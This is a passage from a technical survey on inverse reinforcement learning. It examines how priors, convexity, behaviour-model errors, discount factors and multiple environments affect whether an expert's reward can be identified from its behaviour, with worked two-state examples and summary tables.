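If each move costs 0.5, the observer can infer from the log-odds that the two costs sum to 1, but each could be anything from 0 to 1. The observer can therefore predict only that, with the door out of A blocked, the expert would choose "move" there with a probability between 0.27 and 0.50. The true probability is 0.38. The observer may also be unable to tell from the data that the constraint is wrong. If the expert gains 0.3 from leaving A and loses 0.3 from leaving B, the two costs sum to zero, so the observer would wrongly conclude that moving is free.

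### Convex costs and definite matrices

Control engineers often require a convex cost, which rules out some odd costs but not the ambiguity. Take the earlier system x' = x + u, whose expert halves its distance from the target at each step. With the scale fixed, the quadratic costs that explain this rule are

0.5x² + (2 − 2v)xu + (2 − v)u²,

where changing v adds a shaping term, and v = 1 gives the true cost, 0.5x² + u². The cost is convex when v is between 0 and 1.5. (At exactly 1.5 the expert's rule is optimal only if the agent has to approach the target.)

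At v = 0 the cost is 2(u + 0.5x)², which only penalises departures from the expert's rule. If the control becomes half as effective, the predicted feedback gain is 0.50 under this cost and rises with v, approaching 0.67 near the upper limit. Convexity therefore narrows the prediction to a range, which includes the 0.59 given by the true cost.

A quadratic cost without linear terms is convex exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite. Requiring the joint matrix for x and u to be positive definite excludes the zero cost and the two ends of the range, but still allows v = 0.001. Li and colleagues require a positive definite R but only a positive semidefinite Q, which excludes the zero cost but allows costs arbitrarily close to zero. Requiring definiteness also doesn't distinguish the true matrix from the recovered one in Sun and Jia's simulation, because both are positive definite.

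The table shows what remains for an optimal expert.

| Constraint | Zero | Constants | Scale | Shaping terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-negative reward | admitted | admitted if not negative | free | any, after adding a constant |
| Reward monotone in a feature | admitted | admitted | free | those that preserve the order |
| Convex cost | admitted | admitted | free | small ones, if the cost is strictly convex |
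| Semidefinite cost matrix | admitted | not in the family | free | a limited range, if the family has cross terms |
| Positive definite cost matrix | excluded | not in the family | free | the same range without its ends |

Earlier work on robot motion proved that the inverse problem is well posed for strictly convex, positive costs. Pauwels and colleagues' objection to narrow families applies here too, especially when the analyst chose convexity to simplify computation and has no evidence that the expert's cost is convex.

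### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A prior can express a preference for some rewards without forbidding the rest. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the expert's actions as evidence about the reward. They start with a prior P(r) and assume that the expert takes action a in state s with probability

exp(αQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s,b)),

where Q* is the value of an action if the expert acts optimally afterwards, and α measures the observer's confidence in the expert. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed actions, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior.

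(The posterior formula that Ramachandran and Amir print treats the sum in the denominator as a constant. It depends on the reward, and without it, adding a constant to every reward would make any data look more likely. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the sum.)

This expert gets no entropy bonus, but its choices again determine the gaps and leave V free. With α = 1 and the true reward, it moves at A with probability 0.711, the same as the entropy-regularised expert. The same set of rewards explains both experts.

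Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax for an analyst with no information, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero if most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior that favours both ends of the range for planning tasks with a few goals. They also state that Ng and Russell's programme returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. The L1 penalty corresponds to the logarithm of that prior, but the margin corresponds less well to the likelihood, because the margin keeps increasing as a gap grows while the likelihood levels off.

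The posterior's peak can be a poor summary. For an optimal expert, every feasible reward explains the behaviour, so the peak under a zero-centred Gaussian prior is the zero reward. The posterior mean is more useful. In the two-state example with state-only rewards and a prior standard deviation of 1, it is −0.56 in A and 0.56 in B. The data determine only that B has the higher reward; the size of the difference comes from the prior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning with the mean reward minimises an agent's expected loss under the posterior.

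### Prior odds that data cannot change

By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two rewards are

P(r₁|data)/P(r₂|data) = [P(data|r₁)/P(data|r₂)] × [P(r₁)/P(r₂)].

If both rewards predict the same behaviour, they give any data the same probability. The first ratio on the right is then 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however much data is collected. The prior can rank such rewards, or exclude one from the start by giving it zero probability, but the data can't eliminate any of them.

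Evidence can overturn an ordinary prior much more easily. Suppose an observer of the noisy expert thinks the zero reward is a thousand times as likely as the true one. About 75 typical choices bring the odds to even, because the zero reward predicts random behaviour. But no number of choices changes the odds between the true reward and its shaped version, because both predict the same behaviour. Under a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 for each of the four rewards, the shaped version starts out about 10³⁵ times less likely than the true reward, and the observer would keep those odds even if the shaped version were what the expert actually wanted.

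### A Gaussian and a sparse prior

For the noisy expert with λ = 1, the rewards that fit are the true reward plus any shaping term. Among these, a zero-centred Gaussian prior with equal variances favours rewards whose values have a smaller sum of squares. With unlimited data, the most probable reward is therefore the one with the smallest sum, which is 0.45, compared with 2 for the true reward. It assigns −0.47 to staying in A, 0.02 to moving from A, 0.47 to staying in B and −0.02 to moving from B. In the section on neural networks, gradient training from zero reached the same reward without an explicit prior.

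The next table ranks some of the rewards that fit by three measures of size. The last column gives the predicted probability of "move" at A with the door blocked.

| Reward (A stay, A move, B stay, B move) | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Nonzero entries | "Move" with door blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.47, 0.02, 0.47, −0.02 | 0.448 | 0.99 | 4 | 0.62 |
| −0.47, 0, 0.47, 0 | 0.449 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.62 |
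| −0.9, 0, 0, −0.9 | 1.62 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (true) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0, 9, 0, −9 | 162 | 18 | 2 | 0.9999 |

A Laplacian prior favors the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is the second row. Choosing "move" as the anchor action and setting its reward to zero gives the same result. An analyst who chose this prior because most rewards are probably negligible would therefore be using the economists' anchor-action convention without realizing it. A prior that only counts nonzero entries doesn't single out one reward, because the last four rows tie, and they include both the true reward and the very misleading one with "stay" as the anchor.

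Shehab and colleagues apply sparsity to changes in the reward over time, choosing the reward that switches least often among all those that fit the behaviour. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as a single constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new interval. They prove that this gives the fewest possible switches.

The preference can still be wrong. Suppose the two-state expert acts for two steps and receives a reward of 1 for each step in B. Another expert receives the second reward in advance, as an extra 0.9 for choosing to go to B on the first step, and receives nothing on the second. Both behave identically, but the second expert's reward changes between the steps. The algorithm would infer a constant reward for both, which is wrong for the second expert.

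A full posterior at least shows that the prediction is uncertain. With unlimited data, a 90% interval for the last column runs from 0.35 to 0.83 if the Gaussian prior has a standard deviation of 1, and covers almost everything from 0 to 1 if the standard deviation is 10. More observations of the same behaviour won't narrow either interval, so the width depends on the standard deviation the analyst chose.

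### A convention in the form of a prior

Priors that look neutral can favour some behaviours over others. Suppose the four rewards in the two-state example are drawn independently from the same zero-centred Gaussian. At γ = 0, each of the four deterministic policies is optimal with probability 25%. At γ = 0.9, heading for A and heading for B are each optimal with probability 34%, moving back and forth with probability 30%, and staying in the starting state with probability only 2%. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, Lazzati and Metelli prove a related result for priors they construct from a given environment. If only the discount factor changes, such a prior can give more weight to rewards that favour one policy than to rewards that favour another.

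How an analyst describes the reward also affects which reward is inferred. Suppose the prior has a common reward level for each state, with a standard deviation of 10, and a departure from that level for each action, with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable reward is then about −0.50 for both actions in A and 0.50 for both in B, the same as for the earlier model with a fast-learning state part. Like that model, this prior favors rewards that depend on the state.

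A prior adds information when it rests on evidence other than the behaviour it helps to interpret. Suppose someone measures the effort of the two actions at A and finds no difference, with a standard error of 0.1. Combining this measurement with the Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 moves the prediction from 0.62 to 0.50. The expert's statement that it doesn't mind which button it presses would serve the same purpose if the observer trusted the statement.

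Knowledge of similar tasks can also help. Ramachandran and Amir tested this on adventure games, where an agent looks for treasure and avoids guards and traps. In these games, states that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, often have similar rewards, so Ramachandran and Amir built a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states. It recovered rewards closer to the true ones than a uniform or an ordinary Gaussian prior did. The improvement came from this similarity, so there is no reason to expect the same prior to help where neighbouring states have unrelated rewards.

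### Learning a prior from earlier teaching

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds a prior from a person's earlier demonstrations to a robot. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may pay attention to the laptop on the table but forget about the distance to people. The method uses the variance in the demonstrations to detect which features the person neglected, and a language model to identify which are irrelevant to the task. It then fits a Gaussian to the posterior and adjusts it for each feature. Well-taught features keep their estimates, neglected ones get a flat prior, and irrelevant ones get a prior concentrated near zero.

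The robot then shows the person pairs of movements, chosen to be as informative as possible, and asks which they prefer. Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm in two scenes, each with four relevant features and four distracting objects, and gave it ten demonstrations. When the robot asked only a few questions, starting from the new prior beat starting from the unmodified posterior by up to 30.8%. The simulated people had exactly the selective attention that the method assumes, but a study with real users also found that the prior significantly improved the recovered rewards.

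In one version the robot also tells the person which features to focus on and assumes that the answer depends only on those. Two rewards that differ only in the other features then keep their prior odds, whatever the person answers. If the language model has wrongly judged a feature irrelevant, these questions can't correct the mistake.

### Testing a posterior's uncertainty

Computing a posterior is hard in large problems, and an approximation can give false confidence. Bajgar and colleagues tested two fast approximations on 100 random 8 by 8 gridworlds with Gaussian rewards for the states. The observer saw five demonstrations of five steps each. As the reference, they used a slow sampling method that draws from the exact posterior. The second column of the table shows how often a 90% interval contained a state's true reward. The third shows the return of a policy planned with the mean reward,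 where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal.

| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| New approximation (QVIRL) | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| Older approximation (AVRIL) | 52.1% | −22.2 |

The older method ties the reward to a single estimate of the action values, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty. A setting controls how strong this tie is. If the tie is too loose, the posterior reverts to the prior, and if it is too tight, the posterior collapses towards a single reward.

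The good coverage of the other two methods is weak evidence that they learned from the demonstrations. If the prior matches the distribution that generated the rewards, as it appears to here, 90% intervals taken from the prior alone would also contain the true reward 90% of the time. The returns are better evidence. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, so in most states the intervals depend heavily on the prior. With a real expert, nobody knows the distribution the reward came from, and a poor prior could make these intervals badly wrong even if the computation were exact.

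## What remains when the expert's rationality is unknown?

Every remedy so far relies on a known rule that turns a reward into behaviour. If the temperature is the only unknown part of that rule, a noisy expert's behaviour still determines the correct ranking of all policies in the original environment, but it no longer determines the scale of the reward. If the whole rule is unknown, every reward is consistent with the behaviour, including the true reward with its sign reversed.

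### An unknown temperature

If the temperature λ is unknown, a noisy expert's behaviour determines only the ratio of reward to temperature. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that assuming the wrong temperature does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies. This holds even if the temperature depends on the reward, as it would for an expert who takes more care when the stakes are high.

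The error matters once an analyst combines the inferred reward with an amount from another source. The two-state expert behaves the same whether its reward in B and its temperature are both 1 or both 3. If it then gets an extra reward of 1 for each step on which it stays in A, it moves from A with probability 0.36 in the first case and 0.61 in the second. When the temperature was known, the analyst could predict the response to a stated extra reward under every convention. When the temperature is unknown, the analyst can't.

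The same problem affects anchor actions. If the anchor's reward is set to zero, a wrong temperature multiplies the whole inferred reward by a constant. If the anchor's reward is known to be some other amount, it stays fixed while everything else is rescaled. Suppose an observer knows that staying earns 0 in A and 1 in B, but assumes λ = 3 when the true value is 1. The observer then infers a reward of 18 for moving from A and −17 for moving from B, although the true rewards are 0 and 1. If the door out of A is blocked, the observer will use these rewards to predict that the expert chooses "move" there with probability 0.998 instead of 0.5.

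### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows how the expert chooses actions. They describe an expert by a reward and a planner, which is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all the expert's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy exactly learns only that the expert's planner produces it from the expert's reward.

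The observed policy alone excludes no reward, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann list three degenerate planner-reward pairs, shown below for the expert who moves at A and stays at B.

| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Always moves at A and stays at B, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving from A and for staying in B, 0 for the other two actions |
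| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving from A and for staying in B, 0 for the other two actions |

The sign reversal in the last row works for any pair. An expert who maximises a reward of 1 in B behaves exactly like one who minimises a reward of −1 in B. Control engineers use this equivalence whenever they describe an expert as minimising a cost, and it is harmless as long as the planner and the reward are used together. It becomes dangerous when someone gives the reward alone to another agent to maximise.

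An agent that can't tell a reward from its negative can't avoid large losses by being cautious. For any policy, the shortfall from the best policy under r plus the shortfall from the best policy under −r equals the difference between the best and worst totals under r, because the policy's own total cancels. At least one of the shortfalls is therefore at least half of that difference. In the example, totals from A range from 0 to 9, so every policy loses at least 4.5 under at least one of the true reward and its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that gives the same factor of one half when every reward is possible.

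Watching the expert in more environments would rule out some of these pairs. If the two actions swapped effects, an expert who wanted to reach B would switch actions, whereas one who simply liked choosing "move" in A would not. But the sign-reversed pair predicts the same behaviour as the original in every environment.

### Does simplicity favour the sensible explanation?

A common response to results of this kind is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A simplicity prior based on this measure halves a pair's probability for each extra bit. They argue that such a prior does not help, in four steps:

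1. Any program for a pair that fits the behaviour also gives a program for the policy, because one short instruction runs the planner on the reward.
2. Once a program has the policy, it needs only a few more bits to output any of the three degenerate pairs. Each of them is therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.
3. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes only a few bits.
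4. Any reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about when people act irrationally, is much longer than the shortest pair.

A perfect chess player shows how the first two steps work. The sensible pair can be a short program containing the rules, a reward for winning and an instruction to search every continuation. The degenerate pair can run the same search and give a reward of 1 to whichever move the search selects. It doesn't have to store a huge table of positions and moves, so it is only slightly longer than the sensible pair.

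The first three steps are proofs, but they assume a programming language in which the operations involved are short. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single character 0. "A few bits" can also matter, since a difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. If the reasonable pair were the shortest, the prior could still favour it over the degenerate ones.

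The claim that a simplicity prior prefers the degenerate pairs therefore depends on the fourth step, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable pair must specify how strongly each bias acts. In one experiment, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. Choosing one reasonable pair would therefore require information that the policy doesn't contain.

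These arguments are weaker than they look. In a known environment, the size of each mistake can be calculated from the policy and the reward, so those sizes add no information beyond the reward. Disagreement between people shows that there are many acceptable pairs, but picking one out of a million takes only 20 bits, and picking the simplest might take fewer. The conjecture also fails for the chess player, whose sensible description is close to the shortest. The conjecture may well be true of people, whose values and biases are much more complicated.

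The result about signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Simplicity gives at most a few bits of evidence for choosing between a reward and its negative, and which one it favours depends on whether maximising or minimising is shorter to write in the chosen language.

### Assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be inferred from behaviour. People routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Since the same theorem applies to people, they must already share such assumptions.

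An assumption about the reward can settle the sign. Suppose each move carries an effort penalty of 0.5 for the noisy two-state expert, and the observer knows that moving is never pleasant in itself. If the expert prefers high totals, its choices imply that the penalties for the two moves sum to 1. If it preferred low totals, the same choices would imply that moving is pleasant, which the observer can rule out. But if moving had no penalty, the observer could not rule out either sign.

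Another approach takes the planner from psychology. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. According to Skalse and Abate, a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues tested many models from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves. Such models narrow the set of possible planners, but the observer still has to decide which departures from a simple goal are mistakes and which are preferences.

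One can try to learn the biases instead of assuming them. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues did this in 2019, learning the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method, then still under review, that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Starting near rationality is a normative assumption. As with neural-network rewards, many answers fit equally well, so the starting point influences which one training reaches.

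Tasks where the observer knows the reward give firmer evidence about the planner. If someone pays the two-state expert to reach A and it goes there, it probably isn't trying to minimise its reward. But the observer must still assume that the expert plans the same way when nobody has specified the reward. Asking people what they want raises a similar problem, because the observer needs a rule that connects answers to preferences.

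### Which mistakes about the expert are harmless?

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much error each model tolerates. Skalse and Abate examine this for the optimal, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational experts, assuming unlimited data. The Boltzmann-rational expert is the noisy expert in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, who gets no entropy bonus.

In this version of the optimality model, the observer treats every action the expert takes as optimal, even an error. If the expert in the two-state example stays in A once in a hundred visits, the observer concludes that staying there is as good as moving. If rewards depend only on the state, that leaves only constant rewards.

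The Boltzmann-rational model is more robust. The inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose the expert is careless in A, with λ = 1, and careful in B, with λ = 0.3. The true gap is 0.9 in both states, but an observer who assumes λ = 1 everywhere infers a gap of 0.9 in A and 3 in B. Moving at A and staying at B is still the best policy under the inferred reward.

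The ranking of other policies can be wrong, though. For an agent that starts in A, moving at every step is truly worth 4.7 and staying forever is worth 0. Under the inferred reward, staying forever ranks higher, because it falls 9 short of the best policy while moving at every step falls 14.2 short. The full ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the temperature is the sole error and is the same in every state.

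Confusing the two noisy models can even change which action the observer infers to be best. Suppose an expert can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or open a menu of ten options that each give zero reward, pick one and finish. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the entropy bonus gives opening the menu a value of 2.07, so the entropy-regularised expert opens it with probability 0.745. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that opening the menu is better.

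Tiny errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. A noisy expert heads for B with probability 0.502 if the reward there is 0.01, and with probability 0.498 if it is −0.01. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behaviour model has this weakness. They acknowledge that their proof concerns rewards close to zero, where the expert is nearly indifferent. A natural response would be to assume a minimum size for the reward.

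### Small errors in the discount factor or the transitions

Skalse and Abate measure errors in the reward with a distance between 0 and 1, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically. They prove that any error in the assumed transitions, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. The same is true of any error in the assumed discount factor if actions have any effect on the next state.

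The reason is that a shaping term for one discount factor isn't a shaping term for another. Adding the shaping term Φ(s) − 0.9·Φ(s'), with Φ(A) = −100 and Φ(B) = 0, to the true reward of the two-state example changes no choices at γ = 0.9. For an agent with γ = 0.8, this term equals the harmless shaping term Φ(s) − 0.8·Φ(s') plus a remainder of −0.1·Φ(s'). The remainder is an extra reward of 10 for every step that ends in A, so the agent goes to A and stays there. At γ = 0.899, the remainder is −0.001·Φ(s'), so Φ(A) = −10,000 has the same effect. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 can't rule out such terms from behaviour.

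Errors about the transition probabilities cause similar trouble if the reward may depend on the next state. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that 1% of moves from A fail. A reward of 1,000 for failed moves and −10.1 for successful ones would seem to average about zero. But every move actually succeeds and earns −10.1, so an agent that maximised the sum of this reward and the true one would never leave A.

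These are worst cases, and they need very large hidden terms when the error is small. Bounding the reward limits them, and correctly restricting its form can remove them. Suppose the noisy expert's reward depends only on the state and the observer believes that 1% of moves fail. The inferred difference between B and A is then 1.001 instead of 1. If the observer instead assumes γ = 0.5, the difference is 1.8, which is only a change of scale in this example.

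Observing several experts with different discount factors normally helps to identify the reward, but only if the observer knows those factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a state-only reward but have unknown discount factors. Doctors, for example, may agree on the goal of treatment but differ in how soon they want a patient off a ventilator. For entropy-regularised experts, Yao and colleagues show that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits the experts' behaviour, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true reward.

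Both outcomes occur in the two-state example. If one expert has γ = 0.9 and another has γ = 0.5, their log-odds of heading for B are 0.9 and 0.5. If the observer assumes discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6, no state-only reward fits both experts. If the observer assumes 0.45 and 0.25, a reward difference of 2 fits both perfectly, although the true difference is 1. Adding more experts wouldn't reveal this error, because halving all the discount factors and doubling the reward gives the same behaviour in this example. In experiments, Yao and colleagues found that with more than two experts only a small set of discount factors fitted.

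Standard algorithms can also fail when they must infer the discount factors. Yao and colleagues show that a simple extension of Ng and Russell's programme may assign the same factor to experts who behave differently. Maximum likelihood may return a reward and discount factors that don't reproduce the experts' behaviour. Its score gives less weight to later steps when the inferred factor is low, so the method can improve its score by ignoring those steps.

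### People who change their minds

Research in psychology suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γ^t. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person now prefers to go home.

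Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. For other kinds, Skalse and Abate define three types of agent:

- A resolute agent sticks to its initial plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve agent doesn't foresee its change of mind, so it buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees the change and never buys.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting and optimal behaviour would misread the naïve agent. If going home is worth 0, buying a membership and then going home is optimal only if paying the fee has a reward of at least 0, so the observer would infer that paying it is not unpleasant.

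Even an observer who knows the type of agent and its discounting can't recover the reward. Skalse and Abate consider noisy versions of these agents in tasks that end after a limited number of steps. The agents choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/λ). For the naïve agent, Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the plan that looks best now. For the sophisticated agent, Q instead uses the plan the agent will actually follow later, before noise is added. Two rewards give the same behaviour exactly when their Q values differ by a function Φ(s) of the state alone. The paper calls this naïve or sophisticated potential shaping, depending on the agent.

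As with ordinary shaping, one number per state can be chosen freely, but the change in reward has no simple formula and has to be worked out backwards from the end of the task. In the gym example, setting Φ to 30 in the last state and 0 elsewhere removes the reward for enjoying the benefits. The other rewards then have to change as follows.

| Reward | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy | Best plan at γ = 0.9 |
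| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise |
| Same behaviour for a naïve agent | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home |
| Same behaviour for a sophisticated agent | −1 | −1 | 0 | Go home |

Suppose a health adviser wants to recommend the best plan for someone who discounts exponentially at 0.9. Exercising is worth it under the true reward but never under either alternative, and the adviser can't tell from the person's behaviour which reward is right. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the weight an agent gives to the next step differs from γ, then for any reward there is another that leads to the same behaviour but has different optimal policies at γ. This holds in every such task where the agent has some influence over which state comes next. They leave open the exact ambiguity for resolute agents, whose choices may depend on how much time has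 passed, and the effects of assuming the wrong discount function.

### Which guarantees survive?

The earlier remedies differ in how much they depend on the behaviour model.

| Remedy | Does its guarantee survive an error in the behaviour model? |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed norm or sum | Yes, it still excludes the zero reward, but the rewards it admits may all be wrong |
| Fixed total gap | Not if the assumed discount factor or transitions are wrong |
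| Large margins | The expert's policy stays optimal in the assumed environment, so repeated mistakes become goals |
| Noisy expert | The ranking of policies survives a wrong temperature, and the best policy survives some other errors under Boltzmann rationality |
| Anchor action | There is still one answer, and a wrong temperature only rescales it if the anchor's reward is zero |
| Restricted family, including state-only rewards | A wrong temperature only rescales the answer if the family allows rescaling, and other errors can distort it |
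| Shape constraints | The constraint itself still holds if it was true, but inferences from choice probabilities may fail |
| Prior over rewards | No, because the posterior leaves out uncertainty about the planner |

Constraining the total gap fails because the observer must assume a discount factor to compute the gaps. The degenerate reward of 1, 10, 0 and −9 has no gaps at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.8 it appears to have two gaps of 1, so an observer who assumes 0.8 can halve the reward to meet the constraint.

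The observer can put a prior on planners as well as rewards, and the posterior then shows more of the uncertainty. But a reward and its negative can each be paired with a planner so that both pairs predict the same behavior, and observing the expert doesn't change the odds between those pairs. The observer therefore still has to decide beforehand how likely the expert is to pursue what it wants.

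## Can more evidence, or keeping every candidate reward, do better?

A second environment can show that a reward is wrong even though it fits everything the expert did in the first. If the expert is noisy and the two environments differ enough, its behaviour in both determines the reward up to an added constant. An observer who can't get such evidence can keep every reward that fits and check whether they all lead to the same answer to the question at hand. If they don't, the observer can still choose a plan by averaging over the rewards or preparing for the worst of them, but the plan will depend on how the observer bounds and weights the set. From here on, we again assume that the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into choices.

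### Watching the expert at the blocked door

Suppose the observer has recorded the behaviour of the noisy two-state expert (λ = 1) in the original environment. The rewards that fit this behaviour are the true reward plus any shaping term Φ(s) − 0.9·E[Φ(s')]. Someone then blocks the door out of A, and the observer watches the expert's response instead of predicting it. The expert chooses "move" at A half the time.

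Both actions at A now lead back to A, so an agent that chooses evenly between them must get the same immediate reward from each. The shaping term adds 0.1·Φ(A) to the reward for staying in A and Φ(A) − 0.9·Φ(B) to the reward for moving. These amounts are equal only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), in which case shaping adds the same constant, 0.1·Φ(A), to every reward.

No further experiment of this kind can determine that constant, because in a task that never ends it adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, whatever the transitions are.

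The argument also requires the expert's reward to be the same in both environments, and the observer can test this only in part. With the door blocked, an expert who leaves B can never return, and under the true reward it stays at B with probability 0.96. A different frequency would show that some assumption is wrong. But suppose the expert dislikes pushing a locked door and loses 0.5 in reward each time it does. It then chooses "move" at A with probability 0.38. The observer would conclude that moving from A always loses 0.5 and that moving from B earns 0.5 more than staying there. This false reward fits the behaviour in both environments perfectly.

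### How different must the environments be?

If two rewards fit the behaviour in both environments, their difference must be a shaping term in each. For every state and action,

Φ₁(s) − γ₁E₁[Φ₁(s')] = Φ₂(s) − γ₂E₂[Φ₂(s')],

where the subscripts refer to the two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if this equation forces at least one of the two potentials to be constant. The other potential must then be constant too.

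This condition is hard to check directly, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues turn it into a rank test in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let U₁ and U₂ be the matrices of shaping terms for the two environments, built like the matrix U in the section on families of rewards. With n states, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when

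rank [U₁, U₂] = 2n − 1.

The matrix has 2n columns, and its rank is at most 2n − 1 because constants are shaping terms in both environments. For the original environment and the one with the blocked door, the matrix has four columns and rank 3, so the pair passes. If the observer has only estimates of the transitions, the columns must be independent by a margin that exceeds a multiple of the estimation error.

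The two environments may differ only in the discount factor, as when two people want the same things but one is more patient. In the two-state example, any two different discount factors are enough in principle, if the observer knows them. The next table compares the true reward with the one we get by using "stay" as the anchor action. Both fit an expert with γ = 0.9.

| Discount factor | Heads for B, true reward | Heads for B, "stay" as anchor |
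| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| 0.89 | 0.709 | 0.729 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.989 |

When the expert's γ is 0.5, an observer can identify the wrong reward within a few dozen choices. When γ is 0.89, the observer would need about 2,000 choices for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Rolland and colleagues show that varying the discount factor works exactly when the transitions pass the rank test for state-only rewards. The courier who alternates between towns and hotels fails that test. Adding 1.9 in the towns and subtracting 1.9 in the hotels is a shaping term at every discount factor, so observing couriers with different discount factors can't reveal whether this term has been added. Skalse and Abate prove a weaker result for arbitrary discount functions. If two functions give the next step different weights and actions have some influence, some pair of rewards produces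 identical behaviour under one function and different behaviour under the other.

Rolland and colleagues tried the test on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. All of them had the rank of 35 that identification requires. In a gridworld with 100 cells, a random move replaced the chosen one 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. This difference was enough to recover an action-dependent reward up to a constant, as was changing only the discount factor. The experts followed the entropy model exactly, so the experiments confirm the algebra but don't show how well the method works on people.

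### Experiments on an optimal expert

An optimal expert reveals less about the reward in each environment, so the observer needs more environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with a given set of states exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Experiments can therefore, in principle, determine any nonconstant reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 fixes both without changing the optimal policies.

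An observer who can design environments can use lotteries to narrow down the rewards. Suppose the rewards in the three rooms are 0.5, 0 and 1, so the expert always goes right in the original corridor. The observer builds an environment in which one action leads permanently to room 1, while the other leads permanently to room 3 with probability p and to room 2 otherwise. An optimal expert prefers the gamble if p is above 0.5 and room 1 if p is below 0.5. The observer halves the uncertainty each time by setting p to the middle of the remaining range, so ten choices locate the reward in room 1 to within a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can impose any transitions needs only a logarithmic number of experiments. They also show that, for an observer with a fixed list of environments, greedily picking the most informative one each time is nearly optimal. *Inferring Transferable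 Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also chooses environments for how informative they are, using the curvature measure described earlier.

None of these experiments can rule out the zero reward, because every policy is optimal under it in every environment. Amin and Singh argue that an algorithm should ignore it, because an indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one with real preferences. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore have to misjudge some agents who aren't indifferent.

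More contact with the expert in the same environment is no substitute for changing the environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends this work to generalising to new tasks, points out that the reward remains ambiguous in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a human and a machine act together. The human can actively teach the machine, but they share a single environment.

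### Several imperfect demonstrators

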